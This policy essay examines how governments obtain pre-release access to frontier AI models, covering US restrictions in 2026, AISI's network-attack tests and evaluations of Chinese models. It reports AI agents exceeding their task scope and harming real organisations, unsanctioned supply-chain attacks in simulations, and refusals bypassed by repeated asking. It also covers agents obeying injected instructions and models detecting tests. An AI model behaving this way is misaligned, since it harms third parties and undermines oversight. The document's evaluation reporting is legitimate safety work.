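Once a developer releases a model, anyone can test it through its public interface. These tests show what an ordinary user can get the model to do and how well its safeguards resist known tricks. But they don't separate the model's ability from the strength of its safeguards.

Suppose a model could complete an attack in 60 percent of attempts, but its safeguards block 95 percent of requests for it. A tester using the public interface would see the attack succeed about 3 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.05). A much weaker model with no safeguards could get the same score. If someone finds a way around the safeguards, the first model's success rate rises to 60 percent, while the weaker model's stays at 3 percent.

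Testers ask for a version with the safeguards removed so that they can separate the model's capability from the effect of its safeguards. For hacking tests, the developer usually switches off its classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous activity. AISI says it does this to assess the maximum capability of models, and that the versions it tests are not on sale. The results overstate what a customer can do with the public product, so a tester who wants to know how much protection the safeguards add needs both versions.

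Access to an early version gives testers more time, and if they find a problem before release, the developer can still fix it, add safeguards or delay the release. But developers often keep changing a model until the last moment, so the released version may differ from the one tested. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, warns against treating pre-release access as inherently better, because tests at that stage reveal little about how useful a model will be in a real operation.

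Internal documents give testers information they cannot get by prompting the model. The documents may show whether the model was trained on hacking problems, what the developer's own staff found, and who inside the company already uses the model. Testers can use this information to choose better tests. However, a developer can only hand over what it has recorded, and outsiders may be unable to tell what is missing.

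Nobody has settled how much access is enough. RUSI points out that the EU's code of practice for developers asks for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. Some security researchers given special access to models do not understand what kind of access they received. It is hard to interpret a tester's report of finding nothing dangerous without knowing what access the tester had.

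### Agreements in May, restrictions in June

The American government widened its own access to unreleased models in spring 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced on 5 May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before release. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, which it had renegotiated to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Together, the agreements covered all three companies with the most capable public models.

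CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The new agreements also allow tests in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of the government can take part. This step is the best documented in the sequence because these details come from the government's own announcement.

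On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national", according to a letter quoted by RUSI. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic found it too complicated to block only foreign nationals, so it suspended access for every customer until it had strengthened the models' security.

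The letter cited technologies essential to national security, and there was also a disagreement over a possible jailbreak. Lutnick sent the letter three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and ten days after Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review. The order wasn't aimed at AISI, but "any foreign national" includes AISI's British staff if read literally.

Later in June, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* attributes this to one unnamed source, who said that two White House offices made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. A memo to staff by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which The Information obtained, partly corroborates this. Altman wrote that a limited release was "not our preferred long term model" and hoped for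 a wider release a couple of weeks later. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

### AISI left out, then let back in

On 9 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had, for the first time, left AISI out of the pre-release testing of one of its models. This was the first sign that the restrictions had reached British testers.

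An explanation followed two weeks later, on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, examines the evidence for each part of the story. Politico cited a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter, and said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. All three sources were anonymous. The White House did not reply to questions, and both companies declined to comment.

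It is less certain that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request. Politico wrote only that the company appeared to have agreed to it. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access abroad. This is consistent with a request made before the launch but doesn't prove there was one.

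The request may also have affected models that were already out. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Reports suggested that AISI would not get to test these models either.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the US government had reversed its position and that developers could again give AISI early access. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed on the record that AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release, and said that Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep that access (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Representatives for President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters (The Straits Times (2026), *US reverses course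 on Britain’s testing of AI models*). The terms of the reversal, and whether American testers still go first, are not public.

Better evidence came in November, when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra a few days before OpenAI released it. This showed that at least one of the two companies had given AISI access to a model before release.

### "Because they're American companies"

The senior official told Politico that the government made the September request to make sure that American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official said the government also wanted to go first "because they're American companies", and described going first as its standing practice for such releases.

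The first reason is serious because a model that can find unknown flaws in software is valuable to whoever uses it first. If American officials have it a month before anyone else, they can look for weaknesses in hospitals, banks and power companies and get them repaired. Each additional organisation with access also increases the risk of theft and spying, especially if it has the version without safeguards, which testers most want. Allies can benefit too. British hospitals, for example, use much of the same software as American ones and will receive the same repairs.

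The official proposed to put Britain second, not to exclude it for good. The testing plan that governments discussed at Bletchley Park in 2023 also made the developer's home country mainly responsible for getting the developer's models tested. If an American model causes a disaster, American voters will blame their government for letting the company release it.

AISI's record gives this argument some support. When it tested Mythos 5 with internet access and without the usual safeguards, the model took actions in 9 of 43 runs that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)). An American official could reasonably ask why a foreign agency should run such tests on a model that the United States has not yet examined.

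But the incident supports secure testing more than it supports American testing. OpenAI describes a similar failure at Irregular, a security company that tests models for it. A setup mistake there let models reach the internet during exercises that were supposed to be isolated. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its hacking tests. The American developer Anthropic also learned from the British test, since AISI's report on Mythos 5 led it to investigate the model's behaviour.

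The second reason, that the company is American, is weaker. It explains why Washington can insist on going first, but not why going first makes anyone safer. President Trump has said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). But AISI is an agency of one allied government and cannot stop an American company from releasing a model.

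The security argument is also much weaker once a model is on general sale, because criminals anywhere can sign up for it. Keeping the model from AISI then mainly deprives a defender of it. The argument still applies to versions without safeguards, and to models like Mythos 5.1 that only selected organisations can use.

Testing in sequence also delays release. If American testers need 30 days and British testers need 14, the developer waits 30 days when they work at the same time and 44 when the British have to wait for the Americans to finish. A developer with close competitors will be tempted to release the model after the first test and skip the second. Parallel testing would let both institutes compare results while the developer can still act on them, though it would give up some of the head start that the White House wants.

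Narayan was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, the minister said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". That caution seems right. An informal request blocked access in September and private lobbying apparently restored it, so another request could block it again.

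RUSI objects more to how governments decide than to who goes first. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to general-purpose models, but a published law sets out its powers, whereas the American scheme depends on a classified threshold. RUSI also argues that without shared standards, each company has to negotiate alone and is easier for a government to pressure. Companies may not resist very hard, since being a trusted partner of the US government can help them win contracts.

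### What AISI's network test added

According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help. No model had completed AISI's earlier simulation, an attack on a small, weakly defended network, until April. Zero Energy has stronger security, and AISI did not deliberately build in a way to breach it.

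AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for the two successful models and an older one:

| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
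|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. The fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The developer's cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not show what a customer could do with the public models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than a typical company's and had no security team watching for intruders. A configuration error also gave the models access to some internal resources that AISI had meant to block, though it did not give them login credentials. But the network had no internet connection, so the models could not look anything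 up online or download tools.

A model that succeeds 78 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all twelve attempts (0.78^12), so the result does not show that the model never fails. Occasional failures hardly matter for judging danger, since an attacker who can afford $168 can also pay for another attempt.

The length of access affects what a tester finds. If AISI had stopped each run after 40 hours, at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes would have counted as failures. AISI tested the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. The median time was over 15 hours, so 12 such runs would not have fitted into four days one after another, and AISI must have run several at once. A tester with fewer staff or computers would have had fewer results.

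OpenAI had already concluded that both models met its "Critical" threshold for hacking. Under OpenAI's definition, a model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems on its own, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI, the British agency, said its results supported the rating. Nothing suggests that the test changed OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

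Still, OpenAI's rating is a company's judgement of its own product, while AISI reached its conclusion with a test that OpenAI had not designed. AISI showed that the model could get through a whole defended network, whereas *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by OpenAI's contractor Irregular, examined what it could do to individual programs. In Irregular's tests, the model found and exploited a flaw in a common browser, but the testers had disabled one of the browser's protections, so the flaw alone would not have given an attacker complete control of an ordinary browser.

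AISI also tests for dangerous behaviour. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, it ran simulated hacking exercises to test whether the model would go beyond its instructions, for example by attacking software that outsiders rely on. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, devotes separate sections to AISI's work on the model's behaviour.

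AISI helped other countries most by publishing its results. The American government may never release its own findings on these models, but a bank in Nairobi can read AISI's report and the British cyber centre's accompanying advice that organisations should act now. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, admitted that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer", which also helps defenders plan.

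The test is now less useful because models that always succeed can be compared only by how quickly and cheaply they do it, so AISI will need harder networks. So far it has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. It expects to test models from other companies, but again needs those companies' permission.

### Countries that rely on other people's tests

Most governments have neither a frontier developer nor an institute like AISI. They can try a closed model after its release, like any customer, and read what others publish. They have almost no influence over which risks the testers examine before release. The June order against Anthropic showed that they can also lose ordinary access overnight.

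RUSI expects such episodes to push countries towards building their own models. British companies including BAE Systems have announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", and regional projects include Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia. A government that controls a model can examine it as closely as it likes, but it learns nothing from this about an American model that someone might use to attack its hospitals.

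The EU is in a better position than most because its AI Office has the legal power to request documents and to evaluate general-purpose models itself or through independent experts. RUSI reports that companies are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator, unlike AISI, which cannot fine them. The EU's powers also depend on a developer wanting to sell in Europe, so they would probably not have helped with Mythos 5.1 while only American organisations could use it.

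Other countries can make an agreement with a government that has access. On 13 October, the day after Narayan's announcement, Britain and Canada renewed a 2024 partnership between their institutes. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they promise regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, new risks and evaluation methods. They will also work on common security standards. They can share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

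The governments were more cautious about testing together. They are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and the text does not guarantee Canada access to any model. Canada mainly gets information earlier and in more detail than the public does. That could be very useful if AISI finds a dangerous ability weeks before it publishes. But Britain can share only what its arrangements with the developers allow, and if the US government blocks AISI's access again, Canada will get less information too.

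Canada also has more to offer in such a deal than most countries, including its own institute, strong researchers and a long intelligence relationship with Britain. Kenya has taken part in the Network's exercises but is outside the Five Eyes. A country with no testing staff could do little with a description of the latest evaluation methods.

Such countries might gain more from a narrower agreement. AISI could run a partner's tasks on an early version of a model, much as the lead institutes ran Kenya's in the joint exercises, and send back the answers for local experts to judge. The partner would never handle the model, so the risk of theft would hardly increase. The arrangement would still need the developer's consent, and probably the US government's.

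## Which models are examined and which are missed

Even if every developer gave testers full access, they would still have to choose which models to test, because companies release far more than anyone can examine closely. In October 2024, AISI said it had focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones in general-purpose abilities. This focus is close to the summit definition and is a sensible place to start, but it leaves out several kinds of model that could do serious harm.

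The table reads the summit definition as a moving one. "Unknown" means that the compute or the test result is not public.

| Kind of model | Summit definition | Compute threshold | Measured-capability test | Access by foreign testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading closed model on release (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Yes | Unknown, probably yes | Yes by OpenAI's own test; NSA result unknown | Yes, AISI for a few days before release |
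| Stronger model used only inside its developer | Yes, if outsiders know it exists | Unknown | Unknown | Very little, and none guaranteed |
| Open-weight model months behind (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Depends on the tolerance | Unknown, probably above the EU's | Strong at hacking in AISI's tests; NSA result unknown | Yes, anyone since November 2026 |
| Small model distilled from a leading one | Usually no | Usually no | Depends on what it learned | Yes if the weights are open, otherwise by permission |
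| A leader of late 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) | No | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, AISI before release |
| Narrow biological design tool | No, though the Bletchley Declaration may include it | Usually no | No, because the NSA tests hacking | Yes if the weights are open |
| Military system | No if it is narrow | Unknown, and EU law exempts it | Unknown | None known |

Only the first row has a yes, or a probable yes, in every column.

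The compute column is mostly guesswork, though outsiders can sometimes narrow it down. Maier (2026) concludes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses the same base as the earlier Kimi K3. The model page *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active per token. At six operations per active parameter, each training token takes about 6.2 × 10^11 operations, so Moonshot would have reached the EU's threshold after about 16 trillion tokens and California's after about 160 trillion. Meta used 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 in 2024, and Moonshot also did a lot of reinforcement learning, so the model is probably above the EU's threshold, but it is much harder to guess whether it is above California's.

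### Risks that begin before release

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so a check at release would have been too late. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI revealed only days later that its models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026).

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI wrote that AI progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially with "risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". AISI had also learned this from its own work, when agents in one of its tests acted against real people and AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI could resume most testing around the start of October, after tightening its controls on internet access and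 adding real-time monitoring. Outside testing before release also involves running an unreleased model, so it carries some of the same risk.

The summit definition doesn't mention release, so a secret model qualifies if it is capable enough. Suppose a company has an internal model that would score 180 on Epoch AI's index, and a model must score within 5 points of the best to count as frontier AI. Claude Fable 5.2, at 174, would no longer qualify, though nobody outside the company could know. Evaluators can avoid this problem by comparing models with the best public ones, but they still have to find out that the internal model exists.

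Legal duties mostly depend on a model's release, as with the reports California requires. The EU requires notice before the main training run, but its rules apply to models that companies put on the European market, so they may not cover a model that its developer never releases. The American test covers an unfinished model only if the developer submits it. These rules can miss risky uses "behind closed doors", as Toh (2026) calls them in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*.

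GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that outsiders have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment. It recommends giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. The evaluators would examine at least how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether its models are aligned. They would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

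Embedded evaluators would help most with internal models, because whether such a model is dangerous depends partly on what the company lets it do. A model that can edit the company's code and start its own training runs needs closer supervision than the same model answering staff questions. But embedded evaluators do not automatically give other countries access. A government abroad might get only the published report, and a quarterly report could arrive when the model it describes is almost obsolete. Britain's AISI has some experience with this kind of work, and in July 2026 it published early lessons from trying to defeat frontier companies' internal monitors.

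OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes an even earlier check, requiring structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that this is still an aspiration. A safety case would be much more convincing if someone outside the company had the right to reject it.

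Britain has no statutory power to obtain models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this among ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework, along with weak controls on training and internal use. AISI relies on the companies' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). AISI said in its October statement that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

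### Weights that nobody can recall

Open-weight models are the easiest for foreign testers to examine, but they are also the hardest to control once they are released, because users can often remove their safeguards. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but testers got round the refusals by asking again a few times, without having to remove its safeguards.

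The Paris signatories acknowledged this risk but also wanted to preserve the benefits of open weights. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient data to another company, and some safety research, including some of AISI's, requires access to the weights.

A developer's main chance to reduce the risk is therefore before it publishes the weights. Moonshot tried to do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by cutting hacking data before the release, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Maier calls Moonshot's account of measuring and reducing the model's ability to write working exploits "frank" and unusual for a launch announcement. Moonshot first offered the model through its own apps and API, and promised the weights by 4 November. Outsiders had less than two weeks to test the model while the company could still decide not to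 publish the weights.

In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level, though neither model completed AISI's hardest network. On 12 June, the US commerce secretary had barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and one other model. Less than five months later, anyone in the world could download a model with comparable hacking ability, at least on these tests.

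Removing some hacking data was not enough to keep Moonshot's model below the level of the best closed models of June. That doesn't mean the precaution failed, because the model might have done even better with that data, and writing an exploit for a particular flaw is a different skill from working through a network over many steps.

Moonshot's cuts may not last, either. AISI studied a similar safeguard for open-weight protein models, in which developers remove dangerous material from the training data, and found it effective and selective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. Hacking data may behave differently from protein data, but if it doesn't, a skilled user could restore much of what Moonshot removed.

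Critics of American restrictions cite the Chinese releases. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that the US government began approving lists of partners for the leading American models in July, the month Moonshot launched Kimi K3. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, warned that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules". This is a good objection to long delays for American models, but a restriction of a few months can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time to repair their systems. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time.

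### Old abilities at lower prices

Opus 4.5 was one of the best models at hacking when Anthropic released it in November 2025. AISI examined the behaviour of a pre-release version, so the model got the attention due to frontier AI under the summit definition. A year later it is well behind the leaders, and it no longer counts as frontier AI if the frontier moves as better models appear. It is still as capable as it was at release, and cheaper models now share many of its abilities.

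AISI calculated that hacking tasks which both models solved every time cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out five months later. At those rates, $1,000 would cover 80 tasks with Opus 4.5 and about 3,570 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ. Even if the true difference were ten times smaller, it would matter to a criminal who wants to attack thousands of small firms with poor defences.

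A definition that moves with the most capable models misses this kind of danger. A fixed test is better for tracking how an ability spreads. One example is "The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it until April 2026, but by late July four publicly released closed models and Kimi K3 had done so. The test is no longer very informative about the leading models, but it is still useful for checking cheap models that nobody would call frontier AI.

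Old test results also need revisiting, because AISI has found that giving agents more computing power during a test changes how capable they appear. A model that failed a test in 2025 with little computing power may pass it with more.

Small distilled models get the least attention. They use little compute, they usually score below the leading models on general tests, and their developers may be too small for evaluators to notice. Distillation may pass on dangerous skills less well than ordinary ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than the best American models. A plausible reason is that a student model learns from the answers it sees, and closed models refuse many requests for working exploits. If this is right, a distilled model's general scores would make it look more dangerous than it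 is. But a later developer could add the missing skill with a modest amount of training, so the small model still needs its own test.

### Biological tools and military systems

A biological design tool might propose new proteins for a drug company. It can't draft a contract or write software, so it falls outside the summit definition, and the NSA's test covers only hacking. Biden's order set a lower compute threshold for such tools, but Trump revoked the order. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, which is ten times Biden's biological threshold but a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

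The Bletchley Declaration could include a narrow biological tool because of the harm it might cause, but it does not require anyone to test the tool. AISI has begun to study the field. Besides the work on protein models, it tested in October whether leading coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. Some developers protect a tool by giving access only to approved researchers, which works less well if a general-purpose agent can reconstruct the tool from a scientific paper. Testing frontier models may therefore help evaluators understand access to narrow tools, but not how dangerous a particular tool is.

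Military systems are harder to examine because governments control them and have strong reasons to keep them secret. A system that only identifies targets is narrow AI, but a general-purpose model that an army uses to summarise intelligence may be frontier AI. Tests of the public version of such a model reveal little about how it behaves with classified data or how carefully officers check its output. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

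Military use also received little attention at the Bletchley summit. In its introduction for participants, the UK government said it wanted to combat misuse by "non-state actors", which covers terrorists and criminals but not armies. That made it easier to invite rival powers, but it also means the shared work on frontier risks barely covers some of the most dangerous uses of AI. Foreign evaluators are unlikely to get access to military systems, though allies could still test the underlying commercial models for relevant faults, such as obeying instructions hidden in a document.

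### How American and British testers examine Chinese models

China does not belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, but Chinese open-weight models are among those that foreign governments have examined most openly. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud chips, using the settings its developer recommended. The US AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models.

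CAISI's first major evaluation covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reports that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The differences in security were much larger. When attacked with a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

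CAISI next examined Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release in November 2025. But it solved only 40 percent of the tasks on the hacking benchmark Cybench, compared with 73.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI also measured censorship by counting how often the model agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The model agreed about 26 percent of the time in Chinese and 7 percent in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the agreement.

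In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. To combine results from different benchmarks, it used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ_i and each task *j* has a difficulty δ_j. The probability that the model solves the task is

p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j))

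A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converts abilities to a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

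DeepSeek's own report made the model look about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI's estimate is probably more accurate, because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included private ones. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's score on one science benchmark, which makes a mistake in CAISI's setup less likely.

In July 2026, the two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the planned release of its weights. This is probably the best example so far of a joint evaluation that mattered while a decision was still open, although the testers had no power over that decision. They asked Kimi K3 and other models to develop attacks based on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser.

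| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score on developing exploits | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws for which the model could run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The American average of 76 percent comes from Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. It completed the whole attack on the simulated network in one of its ten attempts, which its average does not show. This matters because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works. The one success shows that the model can complete the attack, though ten attempts are too few to measure its success rate accurately.

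### Problems with these evaluations

The scores, and the lag they show between models, depend partly on how CAISI weights its benchmarks. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, it gave equal weight to five subjects. Hacking and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each and mathematics had three, so the hacking benchmark counted three times as much as each mathematics one. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worst at hacking and abstract reasoning. It trails GPT-5.5 by about 20 percentage points when the five subjects are averaged, and by about 14 when all nine benchmarks count equally. CAISI's choice is defensible because both models got nearly every mathematics question right, so those benchmarks showed little difference between them.

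In the Kimi K3 assessment, the model's overall hacking score came from a single benchmark, while the other models' scores came from several. AISI admits that its July study probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it did not look for the best way to use each one. Limits on how much text a model can process also lead to underestimates of models that need many steps. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* is more favourable about the model's skill. The company ran its own copy of the model and found strong performance on bounded tasks, including some browser attacks. It used different tasks, so the two results can both be right.

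The official tests also focused on what Kimi K3 could do and did not examine how it behaves when nobody asks for an attack. Anzen Research, a little-known audit group, tried to study this behaviour. It found that the model almost always recognised that it was being tested, and that its rate of misaligned behaviour varied several-fold with the configuration. AISI studies such behaviour in depth in American models before release. Equally careful studies of Chinese models would be useful, since nobody can withdraw those models if a problem appears later.

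The US government also promotes its own AI industry, which makes it a poor judge of foreign competitors and gives people in Beijing reason to distrust what it publishes. When the first DeepSeek evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. Chinese models were also always likely to do worse on the test of Communist Party narratives.

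The figures are more balanced than Lutnick's comments. In September 2025, CAISI reported that an American model cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Seven months later, it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks, a finding it would have left out of pure propaganda. British participation in the Kimi K3 test also adds some credibility, though less than Chinese or neutral participation would. Since the weights are public, a sceptical government can also run its own tests.

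American and British results do not always agree. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall. On AISI's short hacking tasks, the model matched one released only five months earlier, but in AISI's longer simulated attack it did worse than one released seven months earlier. Each result is useful to a reader who knows which ability was tested.

In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" that give early warning of danger and "red lines" that models should not cross. These lines resemble the thresholds that Zhipu AI and other companies promised to set at the Seoul summit.

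Chinese and Western institutions worry about many of the same AI abilities. A joint exercise could start with a Chinese open-weight model that both sides already have, which would avoid any dispute over access. Sharing the test methods would still be sensitive, especially those for hacking ability.

### Harms from ordinary systems

Suppose a company sells software that screens 2 million job applicants a year, half of them women, and it wrongly rejects an extra 2 percent of the women, or 20,000 a year. The software may be simple and cheap, and it would not meet any of the tests for frontier AI in the table. Neither would many of the systems that police use to recognise faces or that warehouses use to set the pace of work.

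Critics of the frontier focus argue that governments are neglecting such harms, which are happening now, in favour of disasters that may never happen. They also think the focus helps large developers, because a company whose product might threaten the world gets meetings with heads of government, and the public hears that the product is extraordinarily powerful. The Bletchley summit had room for only about 100 participants, who were unlikely to include people who had lost a job or a benefit because of an ordinary algorithm.

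Defenders reply that a frontier rule puts the burden on a few rich companies and leaves small firms alone. They can also point out that the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process were already working on the harms that the British government left out of its 2023 summit. The summit's Bletchley Declaration also acknowledges the need to address fairness, privacy and bias.

The defence is fairly convincing for ordinary systems. A rejected job applicant needs a right to see the evidence and someone to enforce the law against discrimination. A hacking expert who tests unreleased models would be of little help, and an employment case does not usually need ten governments to agree on a method. If governments cancelled every frontier evaluation, the evaluators would not automatically make good labour inspectors.

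That argument is less convincing for harms that frontier models cause themselves. The summit excluded some subjects as well as some systems, so discrimination by a leading chatbot was outside its main focus. Evaluators who already have access to the chatbot could test it for bias with little extra work. The Network's language exercises included privacy, which suggests that joint testing can cover more than catastrophes. Britain moved in the other direction in February 2025, when the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

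Leaving other harms to other forums also works only if those forums act. The Commons committee avoids the choice by recommending powers over frontier models together with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and a digital rights framework with remedies for the people affected. Such a framework could help the rejected applicants without anyone having to decide whether the screening software was frontier AI.
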